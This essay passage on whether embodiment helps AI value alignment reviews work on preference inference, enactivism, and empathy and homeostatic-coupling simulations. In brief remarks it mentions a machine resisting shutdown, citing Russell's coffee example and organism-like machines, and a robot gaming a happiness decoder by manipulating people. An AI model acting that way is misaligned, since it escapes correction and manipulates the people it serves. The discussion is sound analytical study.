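A language model could draw on general knowledge of what people care about to propose features that nobody has programmed or demonstrated. Asked why a person might carry coffee around a laptop rather than over it, a current model will almost certainly mention spills. Developers could turn each suggestion into a feature and use a particular person's choices to estimate how much it matters to them.

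But the question about the coffee already mentions the laptop, and a language model planning a task may not mention it unprompted. Ten detours could help, because the path-length model assigns them such a low probability that the robot can detect that the model is missing something before identifying what it is. The robot could then describe the trips to the language model and ask what might explain them. It would have no such warning the first time it encountered a napkin with a drawing on it.

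Asking for more suggestions makes it more likely that a wrong one will fit a handful of choices by chance. The route round the laptop may also avoid a loose cable, the edge of the desk and a sleeping cat, so the detours don't show whether the person wants to avoid the laptop or one of the others. The person could settle this by moving only the laptop, or by saying "mind the laptop".

### What a body adds

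People can correct a robot that has a physical body by pushing it. A push is quick, happens at the moment of the mistake, and conveys details of speed and posture that most people would struggle to put into words. A robot that shares a person's space and has to get round the same desk can also compare the person's route with routes it could take itself, and so estimate how much extra effort the person's detour took.

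But much of this doesn't require a physical robot. Ngui and colleagues collect corrections in extended reality, where people move a virtual arm and virtual objects, so nobody has to hold real coffee over a real laptop to show where it shouldn't go. Pushing also can't express every preference. If the parents want a cup kept away from the laptop, they care about the distance between the two, and pushing an empty robot arm doesn't change that distance.

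The shape of a robot's body may affect how well people can teach it. In *Morphology dictates a robot's ability to ground crowd-proposed language* (Mahoor, Felag and Bongard, 2017), viewers of a live video stream typed commands to simulated robots with ten kinds of body and voted on whether each robot had obeyed. In a month, 550 people contributed 516 different commands and 12,247 such votes. The researchers then trained networks to predict the votes from a robot's movements. They had enough suitable data for eight of the ten kinds of body, and only for the commands "move" and "stop".

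Predictions were most accurate for the starfish-shaped and table-shaped robots, although the advantage wasn't statistically reliable over every other body. For a four-legged walker, predictions were no better than when the researchers shuffled the votes at random. The starfish and the walker both had four legs, 21 sensors and 8 motors, so those numbers can't explain the difference.

Mahoor and colleagues suggest that viewers may have voted more consistently on some bodies because it was easier to judge whether those bodies were obeying, but they haven't verified this. If they are right, the benefit came from how easily people could interpret the robot's movements, not from anything the robot felt. Prediction errors also remained high, and a robot that can predict whether viewers will say it moved is still far from being able to predict whether parents will be upset. The study is a reason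 to choose a robot's shape carefully, but it doesn't show that the shape should be human, because none of the ten bodies tested was.

### Can people do without words?

In *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, the philosopher Travis LaCroix (2024) argues that robust value alignment requires linguistic communication, which he thinks researchers have paid too little attention to. He regards alignment partly as a coordination problem between parties who know different things. Simple signals can coordinate simple aims, but people's aims are complicated and change with circumstances. Language lets people combine words into new sentences, so they can explain those aims in as much detail as they need.

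LaCroix's main evidence is that parents pass on many subtle norms, largely by talking, to children who have human-level intelligence and limited obedience. Language also lets people refer to things that are somewhere else or haven't happened yet. A person couldn't convey "keep that one, she made it for her grandfather" by pushing a robot's arm, and a robot would have to see a great many tidy rooms to guess it. LaCroix also argues from early AI, comparing its fixed symbols with the fixed objective functions of current systems.

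This makes a good case for LaCroix's weaker fallback claim, that language is highly valuable for alignment. His stronger claim faces the same objection as the claim that caring requires a body: people's reliance on language doesn't show that nothing else could work. A dog doesn't need sentences to learn which sofa its owner wants to keep clean. LaCroix could reply that this is a simple value and that alignment with a dog isn't robust, but then his claim would depend heavily on what he counts as "robust".

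He also notes that people with less common ground seem to need richer language. A guest at the dinner table can respond to a glance at the napkin because the guest already knows about children and parents. A machine that shares less with the family would need a longer explanation. The family could leave more unsaid if sharing a home or a similar body gave the machine more common ground with them.

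### Telling wants from mistakes

Words, pushes and tidy rooms all result from people's behaviour, and people make mistakes. The choice formula treats mistakes as random noise, but many are systematic, such as underestimating how long a job will take. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask whether a machine could learn from behaviour alone which actions are mistakes, even if it already knew exactly what the person would do in every situation.

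They describe a person by two things, a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns the reward into behaviour π and contains all the person's skills and biases:

*p*(*R*) = π.

The machine knows π and has to recover *R*. But for any reward function at all, some planner would produce the same behaviour. Consider four explanations of the person who carries coffee round the laptop:

- They want to protect the laptop and plan fairly well.
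- They want to soak the laptop and plan so badly that they nearly always do the opposite of what would achieve it.
- They want nothing and just happen to move this way.
- They want only to make whichever movement they are making.

Under the choice formula, the first two explanations can be impossible to tell apart. If we reverse the sign of every reward and also assume that the person favours low rewards instead of high ones, the two changes cancel, and the probability of the detour is still exactly 0.83. Further observation can't distinguish the explanations, because they predict the same behaviour in every situation.

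Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when theories fit equally well, favours wrong answers about what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. The reversed explanation is only slightly longer than the sensible one, because it adds two minus signs. Explanations in which people want nothing, or want whatever they do, are among the shortest. A sensible explanation would have to specify exactly how each bias works, for example why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

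Armstrong and Mindermann prove the results about the short and reversed explanations, given a reasonable choice of programming language. They conjecture that any sensible account must be long, and support this with evidence about biases and about disagreements over what counts as rational. Machines might still learn values, but they would need what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, which they can't get from observation alone. People must already share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about when somebody has made a mistake.

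A human-like body might give a robot some of the assumptions it needs to infer what people value. A robot whose own hand sometimes slips on wet glass would have a reason to treat a dropped glass as an accident. One that got tired climbing stairs might understand why someone left the laundry at the bottom. To use this experience, the robot would have to assume that people resemble it and that its own slips are mistakes. Developers could give a bodiless system similar assumptions about people directly. Text is another possible source, since it is full of remarks such as "he didn't mean to". But a statement about what someone wanted is itself behaviour, so relying on it requires assuming that such statements are accurate. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

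Giving a robot a body also wouldn't settle the cases that people get wrong. Psychologists have found that people are often blind to their own biases, and researchers identified many common biases only recently, even though they all had human bodies. A robot built to reason and feel as people do might have the same biases and be no better at noticing them.

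## Would a machine built like a human share human values?

Cannon thinks engineers should make AI systems as similar to human beings as possible. This would include making them alive in some sense, not just giving them bodies that slip and tire. He bases his argument on enactivism, the view in cognitive science that minds arise from the way living things sustain themselves.

### What a cell has at stake

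Enactivists usually start with a single cell. Chemical reactions inside the cell build its membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals together so the reactions can continue. In the 1970s, the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela named this circular process autopoiesis, or self-production. The process takes energy and raw materials, and a cell that can't get them falls apart.

Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, draw on an argument from the philosopher Hans Jonas. A torpedo that homes in on a ship senses and steers, much as an animal does. But the torpedo exists whether or not it is running, while an animal exists only as long as it keeps itself alive. Jonas concluded that only the animal has anything to be concerned about. Like the torpedo, a home robot with a flat battery still exists, and it will work again when someone charges it.

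A cell that has to keep itself going can't treat everything around it alike. Sugar helps it and strong acid threatens it, although neither is good or bad in itself. Enactivists call this sorting sense-making. According to Froese and Ziemke, self-production alone provides only a crude standard for sorting, because anything that doesn't destroy the cell counts as equally fine. For some survivable conditions to be worse than others, the cell also needs what the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo calls adaptivity, the ability to detect that it is drifting towards the limits of what it can survive and act to turn back.

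Froese and Ziemke contrast this with an imaginary robot that drives around on a table, and whose rules are to keep moving and not to fall off. If an experimenter added a rule that it must stay on the left half, the robot would break that rule by crossing the middle, but nothing would become better or worse for the robot. They take the same view of robots with inputs labelled "hunger" and "thirst". The inputs affect what the robots do, but the labels record only what the designer had in mind.

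The fact that a system has to keep itself going may not show that it is concerned about anything. *Living systems* argues that the way organisms and their surroundings affect each other doesn't justify the enactivists' talk of purposes. A chemist could presumably describe everything a cell does without mentioning what is good for it. Froese and Ziemke admit that their claim doesn't follow by strict logic, and they ask readers to judge it by how well the whole theory fits together. That is reasonable for a theory of life, but engineers would want firmer support before building AI systems around it.

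### Engineering something that makes itself

Froese and Ziemke draw two design principles from this account:

1. The system must create and maintain its own identity, on at least one way of describing it.
2. The system must be able to regulate its own dealings with its surroundings in relation to a viability constraint, meaning a limit it has to stay within.

They call the first principle the hard problem of enactive AI. If an engineer assembles the system, its identity comes from the engineer. Artificial evolution has the same problem, since somebody has to specify the candidates the algorithm selects from. The engineer should instead set up an environment in which an agent forms by itself, and have "no direct influence at all" on the agent.

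Froese and Ziemke mainly wanted better models of living minds, and they acknowledge that it is useful for ordinary machines to stay intact when they lose power. Their first principle is a more serious problem for value learning, because it makes an agent's goals its own by preventing the designer from choosing them. If an agent formed in a suitable mixture of chemicals, it would probably resemble a bacterium and have a bacterium's concerns.

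The paper even defends this kind of simplicity. Dreyfus had objected that a machine would need a model of a body very much like ours. The paper replies that researchers should look for the simplest agent to which anything is significant at all. This is a good answer to the question of how anything can matter to a machine, but the family at the dinner table needs a machine to which a child's drawing matters. Cannon recommends the paper as an excellent resource for making AI similar to humans, but its principles would at most produce a machine similar to living things in general.

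### From similar beings to similar values

Cannon presents his case as two short arguments. The first concerns where values come from:

1. What a being values depends on what is relevant to it.
2. What is relevant to a being depends on what kind of being it is.
3. So what a being values depends on what kind of being it is.

The second applies this to AI:

1. What a being values depends on what kind of being it is.
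2. Beings of similar kinds will share values.
3. So if AI systems and humans are similar kinds of being, they will share values.

Cannon supports the link between relevance and kind with the enactive picture of the cell. What a living thing needs to survive determines what it can notice, which he calls its "domain of relevance". It doesn't first receive a neutral list of facts and then work out which ones matter.

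He argues that most other approaches to alignment try to specify the objective correctly and expect it to determine what is relevant. He traces this to a common definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The definition takes the goal as given, so a machine could be extremely intelligent in this sense and still solve the wrong problem.

Cannon's main example is a proposal by Stuart Russell, who wants machines to have no fixed objective of their own. Russell's machine would aim to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain about what they are, and learn them from human behaviour. It would ask permission when in doubt and let people switch it off. Cannon accepts that this is safer than a fixed goal, but thinks people would still be specifying a goal, only at a higher level, and that nothing guarantees a cautious machine will ever come to understand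 what people want.

He describes the alternatives as a spectrum. At the "low bandwidth" end, a machine reasons as people do but gets its values from outside. At the "high bandwidth" end, it has values of its own because it is the same sort of being as a person. He considers the two approaches compatible and expects the second to be much harder.

To achieve this, he suggests giving AI four features of human life. It would be embodied, so it would always be in a particular place, and embedded in physical, social and technological surroundings. It would be extended by tools, as people are by their phones. It would also be enactive, which means precariously alive.

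These four features are not unique to humans. A crow has them all: it has a body, lives in a flock, uses a twig to pull insects out of logs, and can starve. It still wouldn't rescue a drawing from the dinner table. Cannon could reply that the crow isn't embedded in a human family. But then growing up among people would explain much of why a person would save the drawing, and it is unclear how much being alive adds.

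### Wanting the same things

Cannon concedes that similar beings can still endanger one another, and gives the example of nuclear weapons, which humans built to use against other humans. He treats this as a limit on how far similarity can produce alignment. It also points to a problem with the second argument, because sharing some values makes beings fight.

If two genetically identical cells share a drop of water with only enough sugar for one, they have exactly the same value in one sense, because each needs to keep itself going. But each needs the sugar for itself. Immanuel Kant, whom enactivists admire for his account of how organisms organise themselves, made the same point about people. He recalled King Francis I of France saying that he wanted the same thing as the emperor Charles V, when each wanted Milan for himself.

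The word "share" is ambiguous. Parents share a concern for their child's drawing when both want it to be safe, but also, in a different sense, when they are divorcing and each wants to keep it. Alignment requires the first kind of sharing, but a machine modelled on an organism would most obviously acquire the second, since an organism's most basic concern is its own survival. This is a problem for Cannon, whose paper opens with Russell's warning that a machine sent to fetch coffee might resist being switched off, because it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. A machine with Cannon's four features would have a reason to resist even without a task to finish.

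The first argument has a similar difficulty with "relevant". An umbrella seller and a couple planning a picnic both find the weather forecast relevant, but they hope for different weather. So we can know what is relevant to someone without knowing what they value. Cannon might answer that relevance in the enactive sense is never neutral, since a cell encounters sugar as something good. That would save the first premise by making value part of relevance. But it makes the second premise much harder to believe, because the umbrella seller and the couple are the same kind of being, and rain that is good for the seller would spoil the couple's picnic.

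Even if values depended entirely on kind, it wouldn't follow that similar kinds have similar values. Who answers a phone call depends entirely on the number dialled, but changing one digit doesn't get you a similar person. Values may be less fragile than that, but someone would still have to show which differences between a machine and a human can be ignored, and Cannon's argument doesn't address this.

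A more modest reading of his proposal survives these objections. He writes that the aim is an "aligned problem-space", not aligned solutions. A machine with a human-like life would then at least notice the drawing, as a dinner guest would, and people could argue with it about what to do. This would be worth having. But noticing what matters to people doesn't obviously require being one of them, as the vet with the lame horse shows.

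Cannon also points out that machines would gradually lose part of their appeal, their tirelessness, as they became more like humans. A home robot that had to eat, sleep and look after itself would clear fewer tables. He suggests that this trade-off may be specific to the enactive approach, and that it should make people think harder about what they want from AI. The trade-off would be less severe if only a few features of human life were responsible for human values, since engineers could copy those and leave out the tiredness, but nobody knows which features those would be.

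### One kind of body, many moralities

Comparing human societies is one way to test whether similar bodies produce similar values. Around 2000, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues had people in 15 small-scale societies play the ultimatum game. One player offers another a share of a sum of money. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the money among the Machiguenga, who farm in the Peruvian Amazon, to more than half among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. In two societies in Papua New Guinea, people sometimes refused offers of more than half, probably because accepting a large gift there obligates the receiver.

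Offers tended to be higher in societies where people traded more in markets and where making a living depended more on cooperation beyond the family. For example, a Lamalera whaling crew has to divide a whale, while Machiguenga families mostly provide for themselves.

People also differ over what excuses a wrong. In 2016, the anthropologist Clark Barrett and colleagues reported on how people in ten societies judged deliberate and accidental harms. Intent made a large difference to these judgments in Los Angeles and very little on Yasawa Island in Fiji. People on Yasawa presumably drop things as often as anyone else, which complicates the hope that a robot with slippery hands would learn to forgive a dropped glass.

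Cannon can fairly reply that these differences are small compared with the differences between people and other creatures. Henrich's 15 societies included none where people behaved as though they cared only about their own share. Perhaps a human-like machine would have values somewhere within the human range, which would be a great improvement on one that could have any values at all. But a family would want more than that from a robot, because the human range includes people who would throw the drawing away, some of them to upset the child.

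It is also unclear whether bodies keep the range narrow. People everywhere have similar brains, grow up dependent on adults, and live in groups that punish cheats. Comparing societies can't separate these possible causes, because no society lacks any of them.

### What the rest of the body wants

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller thinks alignment researchers have neglected the body in another way. They study people's stated wants and choices, which both come from the brain, about 2% of a person's weight. The rest of the body keeps its temperature and blood sugar within limits, destroys cells that might become cancerous and sustains pregnancies, mostly without the brain's knowledge. Miller argued in 2022 that these processes embody values that AI should also respect.

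In one of his examples, a self-driving car can't avoid a crash. A professor might want it to protect her eyes and hands, while a dancer might care more about her knees. In another, a jujitsu student might tell a robot sparring partner to come at her as hard as it can. She doesn't mean it literally, and the robot needs to be given or work out how much force her elbow will take before a ligament tears, even though she couldn't say.

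Miller's approach also helps with people who can't give feedback, such as babies or patients in a coma. Reward-learning methods that rely on choices, pushes or words learn little from them, but a racing pulse or falling blood sugar is at least some evidence of what they need.

This is an argument for teaching machines about bodies, whereas Cannon argues for giving them bodies. If anything, Miller's examples suggest that people learn surprisingly little about the body from having one. People have always had livers and gut bacteria, but they learned what these do by dissecting corpses and running experiments. Doctors didn't know until the 1980s that a bacterium could cause stomach ulcers. A language model trained on the medical literature can describe the pancreas in far more detail than most people can.

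It is less clear that the body's goals are values. Miller argues that even a thermostat has goals in a sense, and that the body's regulating mechanisms have goals in the same way, except that these mechanisms evolved. But Froese and Ziemke argue that a thermostat's "agenda" belongs to whoever designed it, and that talk of its concerns is only a metaphor. They would accept that a whole organism has its own goals, but that doesn't establish that each of its mechanisms does. When Miller asked his Twitter followers whether human bodies have unconscious values, 35% of about 1,550 people said they literally do and 40% said they don't.

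Treating every evolved goal as a value would also have strange results. Evolution shaped human bodies to reproduce, so a machine that respected the body's goals might object to contraception. Miller doesn't suggest this, and he accepts that the body's goals shouldn't always take priority. He thinks a machine might put them first when a girl with anorexia says she shouldn't eat, but might defer to the brain when someone with a terminal illness wants to stop fighting it. These judgements seem right, but the body's goals can't distinguish the two cases, because survival is the body's goal in both. We tell them apart by considering the person's life as a whole, including what they would want if they were well.

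### Judging a pain one has never felt

Some people are born unable to feel pain. Scientific American's *MIND on Pain* describes a boy in Pakistan who entertained others by sticking knives into his arms and leaping out of trees. He died jumping off a roof. If understanding what hurts other people requires having felt pain, people with this condition should be bad at it.

In *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006), Danziger and colleagues compared people with this condition, called congenital insensitivity to pain, with people who feel pain normally. They used three kinds of evidence about other people's pain:

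| What participants judged | People born insensitive to pain, compared with others |
|---|---|
| Descriptions of painful situations | No difference in ratings |
| Facial expressions | Very similar readiness to infer pain |
| Videos of painful events in which nobody visibly or audibly reacts | Lower and more variable ratings, with weaker emotional responses |

The first two results are strong evidence against the claim that knowing about pain requires having felt it. The participants had learned from other people which situations hurt and what a face in pain looks like. The third result shows that experience helps when viewers have to infer pain without seeing a face or hearing a scream. People who had never felt pain tended to underestimate it when they watched such a video of somebody trapping a finger.

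In the insensitive group, people who scored higher on emotional empathy also gave higher pain ratings. Danziger and colleagues found no such link in the comparison group. They interpret this to mean that people who can't draw on remembered pain have to make up for it with empathy, and that some do this well.

A later brain-imaging study by Danziger's group fits this account. According to *Walking a fine line*, a review of empathy in doctors, two brain areas that respond to seeing others in pain were active in both groups. The British Psychological Society reports that, in the insensitive group only, people with higher empathy scores showed more activity in areas associated with taking another person's perspective. Another review, *The Anatomy of Suffering*, cites the condition as an example of blunted responses to others' pain. Both descriptions can be correct, because the same people can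 respond to a grimace and still underrate an injury when the injured person doesn't grimace.

Experiments that change how much pain people feel suggest that most people use their own pain when judging someone else's. The Association for Psychological Science's *'I Feel Your Pain'* describes studies in which volunteers took a placebo they believed was a painkiller. They then gave lower pain ratings both to their own electric shocks and to those they saw another person receive. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* reports that when hypnosis dulls a person's own pain, their brain also responds less to other people's pain. So bodily experience is one ordinary way to understand pain, although people born unable to feel pain show that it isn't the only way.

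Feeling more pain doesn't always make people more concerned for others, either. *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* reports that people with spinal injuries scored lower than healthy people on taking others' perspectives and on concern for them, and links chronic pain with being less inclined to help. The injuries had also cut off much of the brain's contact with the body, so pain may not be responsible for the lower scores. By contrast, Neuroscience News' *Mirror-Pain Synaesthetes* covers a study in which people who physically feel pain when they see others hurt were more likely to help. Their pain seems to matter because somebody else's injury causes it. Giving a robot pain sensors in its own gripper wouldn't produce that connection.

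The videos are the part of Danziger's study most relevant to machines, because a robot is most useful if it can act before anyone screams, when the child's hand is near the hot pan and every face in the kitchen is calm. People who had never felt pain did worst when they had no such reactions to read. Models also recognised danger less well in video than in written descriptions, though possibly for other reasons. The insensitive participants differed from a machine without a body, since they could feel touch and fear and had grown up among people who told them when something was going to hurt. A machine that has never felt anything might do worse than they did, or it might do better if its developers trained it on thousands of videos labelled with the injuries that followed.

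### Does disgust make people stricter?

Moral judgement might depend on the body more directly than judgements of pain do. People describe cheating and cruelty as disgusting, and some psychologists have suggested that the bodily feeling of disgust helps produce the moral judgement. In an experiment published in 2011, people who had drunk something bitter judged wrongdoing more harshly than people who had drunk something sweet or neutral. If results like this held up, a machine that couldn't physically feel disgust might lack part of what makes people condemn wrongdoing.

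Findings that disgust makes moral judgements harsher haven't held up well. *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, a 2015 meta-analysis by Landy and Goodwin, combined 50 published and unpublished studies in which researchers induced disgust before or during a moral judgement task. On average, disgust made judgements harsher by 0.11 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen disgusted person would be harsher than a randomly chosen undisgusted one about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if disgust had no effect. The effect was largest for unpleasant tastes and smells.

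Even this small figure is probably too high. Studies that find an effect are easier to publish than studies that don't, and when Landy and Goodwin allowed for this, the estimate fell to −0.01. They add that flaws in many of the experiments make the original figure an upper bound. *The Effects of Disgust on Moral Judgments* later tested 1,412 people and again found that disgust didn't directly make their judgements harsher. It also found no effect that depended on how sensitive people were to their own bodily states.

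These experiments tested only whether a passing feeling changes a verdict on something unrelated. They don't show whether people who had never felt disgust, fear or affection would have developed moral concepts at all. Experiments on adults can't easily answer that, because adults already have moral concepts. The results do count against the idea that each moral judgement draws on how the body happens to feel. If that idea were true, a judge without a body would be unreliable from one case to the next.

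Lasting differences between people may matter more than passing feelings. People who are easily disgusted tend to condemn crime and gay marriage more strongly. This is a correlation, and upbringing or religion might explain both the disgust and the condemnation. But if the link comes partly from the body, an engineer who followed Cannon's advice and copied the human body faithfully would also build in a tendency to condemn gay marriage.

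## Would a machine with needs of its own care about ours?

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, the neuroscientists Man and Damasio (2019) propose building machines that, like the human body, can come to harm. Copying the whole body would also copy its disgust and its need for sleep. Like Cannon, Man and Damasio object to defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, because the definition leaves open whose goals these are. They propose that a machine should have an overarching goal of its own, to preserve itself. Living things pursue that goal through homeostasis, keeping internal conditions such as energy or temperature within the range the body needs to function.

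Man and Damasio look to soft robotics for suitable bodies. Engineers have already made electronic skins that detect where damage has occurred and soft materials that can heal themselves. Man and Damasio argue that feelings in animals express how well the body is doing and help to regulate behaviour. A machine that monitored its own condition might gain an equivalent, and with it a reason to care about what it does. They conclude, in a passage quoted by the popular website Nerdist, that such robots might benefit from "acting as if they have feeling", even if they never had inner experience in the human sense.

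Some evidence suggests that vulnerability helps a machine learn. In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) built a neural network whose classifications affected its own computing machinery. When the relationship between labels and data kept changing, this network adapted better than an ordinary one, and its advantage was largest when the changes came fastest. A home robot built this way might quickly learn a family's new recycling rules. Whether it would care about a child's drawing is a separate question. Researchers have begun to study a simpler version, in which one simulated creature has food and another is hungry.

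### Reward as relief

Most of these studies use homeostatic reinforcement learning, in which the reward comes from the state of the agent's body. In the version that Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, worked out for animals, *H* is the body's current state, such as its temperature and blood sugar, and *H*\* is the ideal state, or set point. The drive, *D*(*H*), measures how far the body is from the set point. The reward for an action is the amount by which the drive falls:

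*r* = *D*(*H*<sub>before</sub>) − *D*(*H*<sub>after</sub>).

Suppose a simulated creature's ideal energy level is 0, its drive is the square of its distance from that level, and a meal adds 0.1 to its energy. Its reward for eating is the drop in drive, multiplied by 100. At an energy level of −0.5, the reward for a meal is 9 points, because the drive falls from 0.25 to 0.16. At −0.1 the reward is 1 point, and at 0 it is −1. The creature can therefore learn to eat when it is hungry and stop when it is full, without a separate rule for either.

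Keramati and Gutkin proved that an agent that maximises this reward also keeps its body as close as possible to the set point over time, provided it weights later rewards less than earlier ones. They compare the agent to a walker who has an hour to get between two points on a hill and wants to spend as little of it as possible high up. The best route goes straight down, stays at the bottom and climbs at the end. If all rewards counted equally, every climb would cancel a descent, and the agent would have no reason to prefer this route to one along the ridge.

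Needs can also make an agent respond to things that don't affect its body directly. In one experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, animals received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, always after the same signal. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the signal came without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal, because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. A simulated agent rewarded for reducing its drive learned the same response.

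A home robot that relied on a parent to plug it in might learn to value the parent's presence, or even the parent's good mood. But it would lose this motive as soon as the family bought an automatic charging dock. The robot would help people who can do nothing for it only if their needs mattered to it for some other reason.

### One agent with food and one without

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) tested when agents with needs of their own would help each other. They took the idea from experiments in which brown capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh when only one of them had any.

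Their simplest simulation has two agents, each with either high or low energy. At each step, high energy has a 10% chance of turning low, and low energy stays low until the agent gets food. One agent, the possessor, chooses at every step between eating the food and passing it to the other agent, the partner, which can't do anything. If either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row, the episode ends and the simulation restarts.

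Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the possessor and trained each of them 20 times:

| What they call the condition | Possessor observes partner's energy | Partner's drive adds to possessor's own | Possessor learned to share reliably |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | No |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No | No |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes | Yes |
| Full empathy | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the two versions with coupling, the possessor's drive was

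*D* = *D*<sub>possessor</sub> + *w* × *D*<sub>partner</sub>,

with the weight *w* set to 0.5. A possessor with coupling that couldn't observe its partner passed food very often, presumably because it had learned that this usually lowered its drive. With both coupling and observation, it was more selective, and passed food more often at the moments when the partner's energy was low.

### The price of passing food

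The simulation is small enough that we can calculate what the possessor would gain or lose by sharing. Yoshida and Man define the drive as −ln *P*\*, known in active inference as surprise, where *P*\* is 0.95 for high energy and 0.05 for low. The drive is therefore about 0.05 when energy is high and 3.00 when it is low, so dropping from high to low energy raises it by 2.94.

A possessor with high energy and a hungry partner can eat its food or give it to the partner. If it eats, its energy stays high. If it gives the food away, it has a 10% chance of going hungry, an average loss of 0.1 × 2.94 = 0.29. But the partner's drive falls by 2.94, and with a weight of 0.5 on that drive, the possessor gains 1.47, for a net gain of 1.18. Without coupling, the possessor would just lose 0.29 by sharing, even if it could observe accurately that the partner was hungry.

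The other situations work out differently. These figures look only one step ahead and compare passing the food with eating it:

| Possessor | Partner | Cost of passing | Gain at weight 0.5 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fed | Hungry | 0.29 | 1.47 | Pass |
| Fed | Fed | 0.29 | 0.15 | Eat |
| Hungry | Hungry | 2.94 | 1.47 | Eat |
| Hungry | Fed | 2.94 | 0.15 | Eat |

Meeting its own needs before helping its partner is a sensible policy for the possessor, but it depends on the weight given to the partner's state. At any weight below 0.1, even a well-fed possessor would do better to keep eating while its partner starved. Above 1, a hungry possessor would feed a hungry partner before itself. The weight doesn't follow from having needs. Yoshida and Man (2024) chose it, and in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* they call the coupling term hypothetical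 and say they introduced it into the reward themselves. In an earlier version of the work, they acknowledged that something more than each agent's own needs seems necessary.

Since reward is the drop in drive, coupling gives the possessor an extra half point of reward for every point of relief its partner gets. Engineers could give the same bonus to a machine with no needs at all. In the one-step calculation, removing the possessor's own drive removes the loss of 0.29 and leaves the gain of 1.47, so the possessor would feed a hungry partner at any coupling weight above zero. Within this formula, the agent's own needs give it a reason not to share, and its concern for the partner comes entirely from the term the researchers added.

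### Fetching food and rescuing the injured

Yoshida and Man then made helping harder in a second simulation, where the possessor moves along a row of five positions with food at the right end and the partner trapped at the left. To help, the possessor has to fetch the food, pass up the chance to eat it, carry it to the partner, and hand it over. Energy is now a continuous number that falls by 0.003 at each step and rises by 0.1 with each meal.

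In the third simulation, both agents move freely around a two-dimensional field, and either can collect, eat or pass food. Each has a 0.05% chance per step of an accident that leaves it unable to move. An injured agent has about 300 steps before it starves, and can recover only if the other agent brings it food. In one recorded episode, the red agent collected a pellet and carried it to the immobile blue agent, which then started moving again.

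The results matched those of the first simulation. In both settings, agents with coupling learned to help and agents without it did not, even when they could observe each other's condition. In the field, either agent might be the next to have an accident, so two agents that rescued each other would presumably both have been better off. This shared risk did not lead agents without coupling to help.

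The agents let their partners die even though a death ended the episode for both. The reward formula includes no penalty for ending the episode, and a well-fed agent earns roughly nothing from each further step because its energy is already close to its set point. So although the agent has needs, it loses roughly nothing when the episode ends.

### Reading someone else's hunger

Until then, the simulator had supplied the partner's exact energy level. Real animals have to infer each other's condition from faces, cries and posture, so Yoshida and Man gave each agent an outward expression, a set of five numbers that a fixed network computes from its energy. The possessor observes its own expression and energy, and trains a second network, the decoder, to estimate the energy from the expression. It then uses the decoder to estimate the partner's energy from the partner's expression.

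The table shows the average number of steps both agents survived in the row of five positions. Where there are two figures, one is for when the possessor observed the partner's raw expression and the other is for when it observed the decoder's estimate.

| Decoder | Partner's state only observed | Coupled to partner | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 356 / 342 | 2,147 | 2,625 / 2,812 |
| Untrained | 368 / 295 | 1,628 | 1,125 / 1,182 |

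An agent that starts at its set point and never eats lasts about 333 steps, so partners in the first column seem to have received almost no food. Coupling increased survival time at least sixfold when the decoder was trained. The advantage of observing the partner as well is less certain, because the 95% confidence intervals for 2,147 and 2,812 overlap.

The second row surprised Yoshida and Man. An untrained decoder turns expressions into arbitrary numbers, yet coupling to those numbers still kept many partners alive for a long time. They suggest the effect has to do with energy being continuous, since it didn't appear in the simpler food-sharing setting. Perhaps some of the numbers happened to move in a helpful direction when the partner ate. The results varied widely, which would fit that explanation.

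The most plausible benefit of having a body in these experiments is that an agent can learn to read others through its own. But this works here because both agents turn energy into expression in exactly the same way. Yoshida and Man justify this by noting that animals of the same species show emotion through similar mechanisms, and a home robot doesn't belong to our species. If it moved slowly and went quiet when its battery was low, and it read people the same way, it would mistake a dozing father for an emergency and conclude that a screaming baby was well.

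Engineers could instead train the decoder on videos labelled to show which people were hungry, frightened or in pain. This might work well, but the robot would no longer be using its own body to understand anyone, and a machine without a body could use the same decoder.

Coupling through a decoder also shares a flaw with Hibbard's proposal to maximise recognised happiness, because it rewards the agent for changing what the decoder reads. In the simulation, the agent can do so only by changing the partner's energy, but a robot could do so by persuading miserable people to smile.

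Homeostatic coupling is also a poor fit for many things people value, because they have no set point as hunger does. A family has no ideal number of children's drawings, for example. If the robot threw one away and the child cried, it would register the distress only after the drawing was in the bin. It might learn to act earlier the next time, as the animals did with the ethanol, if it could work out which of the things it had thrown away had made the child cry.

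### A smaller version with its workings exposed

Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, rebuilt the experiment with a hand-designed controller that plans ahead but doesn't learn. As before, observing the partner's need made no difference and coupling produced help. The helping stopped when Sanyal switched off the coupling or fed it an incorrect reading of the partner's energy. He points out that with the coupling weight at zero, the partner's state cannot affect the controller's choice, so the result doesn't show that observation would be useless in a richer system.

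The required weight varied widely with the conditions, and this is the more informative result. In a single choice between eating food and passing it, the agent shared only when the weight was above about 0.91. Unlike the well-fed possessor in the calculation above, this agent still had something to gain from eating. In a longer task, where it had to carry food along a corridor, a weight of 0.25 was enough. But when Sanyal changed the conditions so that staying alive used more energy, no weight he tested, up to 1, led to a rescue.

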